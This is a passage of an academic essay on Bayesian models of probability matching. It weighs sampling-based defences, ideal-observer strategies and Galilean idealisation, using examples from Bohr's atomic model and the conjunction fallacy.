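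By Jones and Love's standard, the sampling defence is an improvement, because it describes a process that psychologists can test. But a theorist who adopts it can no longer predict choices between the two lights from the odds and payoffs alone, which would be enough for an ideal chooser. The theorist also needs to know how long a sample takes, whether the person imagines single outcomes or long-run frequencies, whether they remember earlier samples, and where their search starts. With the same 70/30 odds and payoffs, these details can determine whether someone guesses at random, matches or maximises.

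*Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* uses Marr's levels to defend the idea that norms help to explain thought. Different mechanisms can carry out the same computation, as with the two ways of sorting bars, so an explanation in terms of the computation can be true whichever mechanism a person has. This argument works well when the mechanisms give the same answers. But someone who draws one sample and someone who calculates the whole posterior give different answers, so we can't explain their behaviour by saying that both carry out the same ideal computation.

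### The ideal as a place to start

Zednik and Jäkel avoid many of these problems by asking less of the ideal. They think Bayesian modelling is best understood as a strategy for discovering mechanisms. Researchers work out what an ideal observer would do, compare this with what people do, and use the differences to guess how people's minds work. When the ideal doesn't fit, researchers adjust it in one of four ways:

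- They add a limitation, such as imprecise eyesight.
- They suppose that people have adapted to an environment unlike the laboratory.
- They suppose that people have unusual beliefs or goals, without claiming that these suit any real environment.
- They accept that people do less well than they could, for example because they answer at random or use an approximation.

Most defences of matching are adjustments of these kinds. Zednik and Jäkel put sampling algorithms in the last group, because the algorithms only approximate the ideal. Vul and colleagues would presumably put them in the first group, since they argue that stopping after one sample can be the best use of a person's time. The difference matters a lot to anyone asking whether people are rational, but it hardly matters to Zednik and Jäkel, because either description leads to the same experiments.

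Zednik and Jäkel acknowledge that this process is unsystematic. Researchers adopted sampling as a theory of the mind partly because statisticians and computer scientists already used it, and a tool's success in one field isn't evidence that the brain uses it. But adopting it gave researchers ideas they could test. For example, Sanborn and colleagues compared several algorithms and found that one that revises a few hypotheses at a time could explain why the order in which people see objects affects how they sort them. Zednik and Jäkel argue that such tests also address the complaint that Bayesian models are unfalsifiable. If an adjustment to the ideal suggests a mechanism, and experiments rule out that mechanism, researchers have a reason to reject the adjustment too.

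Zednik and Jäkel call the question of rationality "a red herring" for this kind of research. An ideal observer is a useful point of comparison even if people are nothing like it. That seems right, and it makes Bayesian models of matching worth having. But defending them this way means giving up the claim that people match because matching is rational.

Hahn is less willing to set rationality aside, and argues that norms are often the quickest way to find a mechanism. People can usually approach a task in several ways. If everyone does the same thing, it may be because their minds can't work otherwise, or because it is the obvious best strategy. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart unless they have worked out which strategy is best. Hahn also warns that researchers can keep adding human limitations to an ideal observer until it behaves exactly like a person. By then the model only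 describes a person, and calling it optimal adds almost no information.

Some Bayesian researchers have dropped optimality altogether. According to Crupi and Calzavarini, Tauber and colleagues argued in 2017 for using Bayesian models to describe reasoning without claiming that people reason well. One of their models includes conservatism, the tendency to change one's mind less than the evidence warrants. Such a researcher could use a Bayesian model of the bar task to estimate what someone believes and a separate choice rule to describe how they answer, and neither would have to be rational. This avoids the inconsistency between Eberhardt and Danks's four claims, because the researcher no longer has to say that people maximise expected utility.

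Crupi and Calzavarini favour something similar, and give research on the conjunction fallacy as an example. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Crupi and his collaborators still count this as an error, but they think people make it because they are responding to how strongly the description supports each statement, a quantity that Bayesian theory defines. They therefore predicted that people would make the mistake less often with "Linda is a bank teller and owns a pair of black shoes", even though people think Linda more likely to own black shoes than to be a feminist. Crupi and Calzavarini report that the prediction was correct.

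### Correcting an idealisation or repairing a theory

The gap between the ideal and people's behaviour doesn't necessarily count against the ideal, because scientists in other fields often start with descriptions they know to be false. The philosopher Ernan McMullin discussed this practice in 1985 under the name Galilean idealisation. A scientist leaves out a complication to make a problem manageable, and can add it back later. If the simplified theory is roughly right, adding the complication should improve its predictions in ways that the theory itself suggests.

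Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is a good example. Bohr at first treated the nucleus as stationary, which implied that certain lines in the spectrum of ionised helium should have exactly four times the frequency of the corresponding hydrogen lines. The measured ratio was about 4.0016. A real nucleus has finite mass, so it moves slightly as the electron orbits. When Bohr accounted for this movement, using masses that physicists already knew, the predicted ratio became 4.0016. If the masses had been unknown and Bohr had chosen them to fit the measured ratio, the correction would have been ad hoc and shown only that the model could be adjusted.

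Uhlmann (2011), in *Post hoc rationalism in science*, accuses psychologists of making repairs of this second kind. He describes a general tendency to call people's judgments rational or optimal once the results are known.

Bayesian modellers might object that they never meant to put every complication back. In 2007 Michael Weisberg distinguished Galilean idealisation, in which scientists simplify a model and later restore the complications, from minimalist idealisation, in which they keep only the main causes of something. A Bayesian model might be minimalist if it included only the evidence a person has. Such a model could reasonably explain why people's beliefs generally move in the right direction, but it doesn't explain matching, because it leaves out what makes people match.

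To count as a correction, the sampling defence should do what Bohr's correction did. There should be independent evidence for the limit on sampling, people should get closer to the ideal when researchers relax that limit, and the theory should predict results beyond those used to construct it.

Some independent evidence suggests that people consider only a few possibilities at once. Icard describes work by the linguist Roger Levy, with Reali and Griffiths, on sentences such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped". Most readers stumble at "tripped" because they have taken "brought" to be the main verb, when it means "who was brought". A model that keeps only a few interpretations reproduces this difficulty, because it can drop the correct one before reaching the last word. When each eye sees a different picture, people report seeing one and then the other. A sampling model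 by Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum also reproduces the pattern of times between these switches, which earlier theories could explain only with special assumptions.

These results make it more plausible that the mind samples, but they don't show how long a sample takes. Vul and colleagues had to guess that duration, and it is still unknown.

The evidence on relaxing the limit is worse for the defence. People maximise more in studies with higher stakes, and their estimates improve when they average two guesses, especially if they make the second three weeks later. Both findings would be expected if people were drawing more samples, but they could have other explanations. In the simplest tasks, however, there is hardly any limit to relax. People guessing where coins are hidden under ten pairs of cups know the odds, face no time pressure and can easily see which colour is likelier, yet many still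 match. The difficulty of Bayesian inference is unlikely to be the reason.

The defence does better on new predictions, at least for judgments other than those about the two lights. Researchers who thought of the mind as a sampler had reason to expect that a person's guesses would become more independent over time, and that naming examples would change people's estimates by changing where their search starts. However, the effect of naming examples supports only sampling that depends on where a person starts, and such sampling needn't produce posterior matching.

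A more direct test would give the same people several different odds. Someone who draws three samples for each prediction will predict a light that comes on 70% of the time on 78% of trials. Without further adjustment, the theory implies that they will predict a 60% light on 65% of trials and a 90% light on 97%. The learning model by Feher da Silva and colleagues, which has no mental samples, gives similar figures for the 70% and 60% lights but only about 90% for the 90% light.
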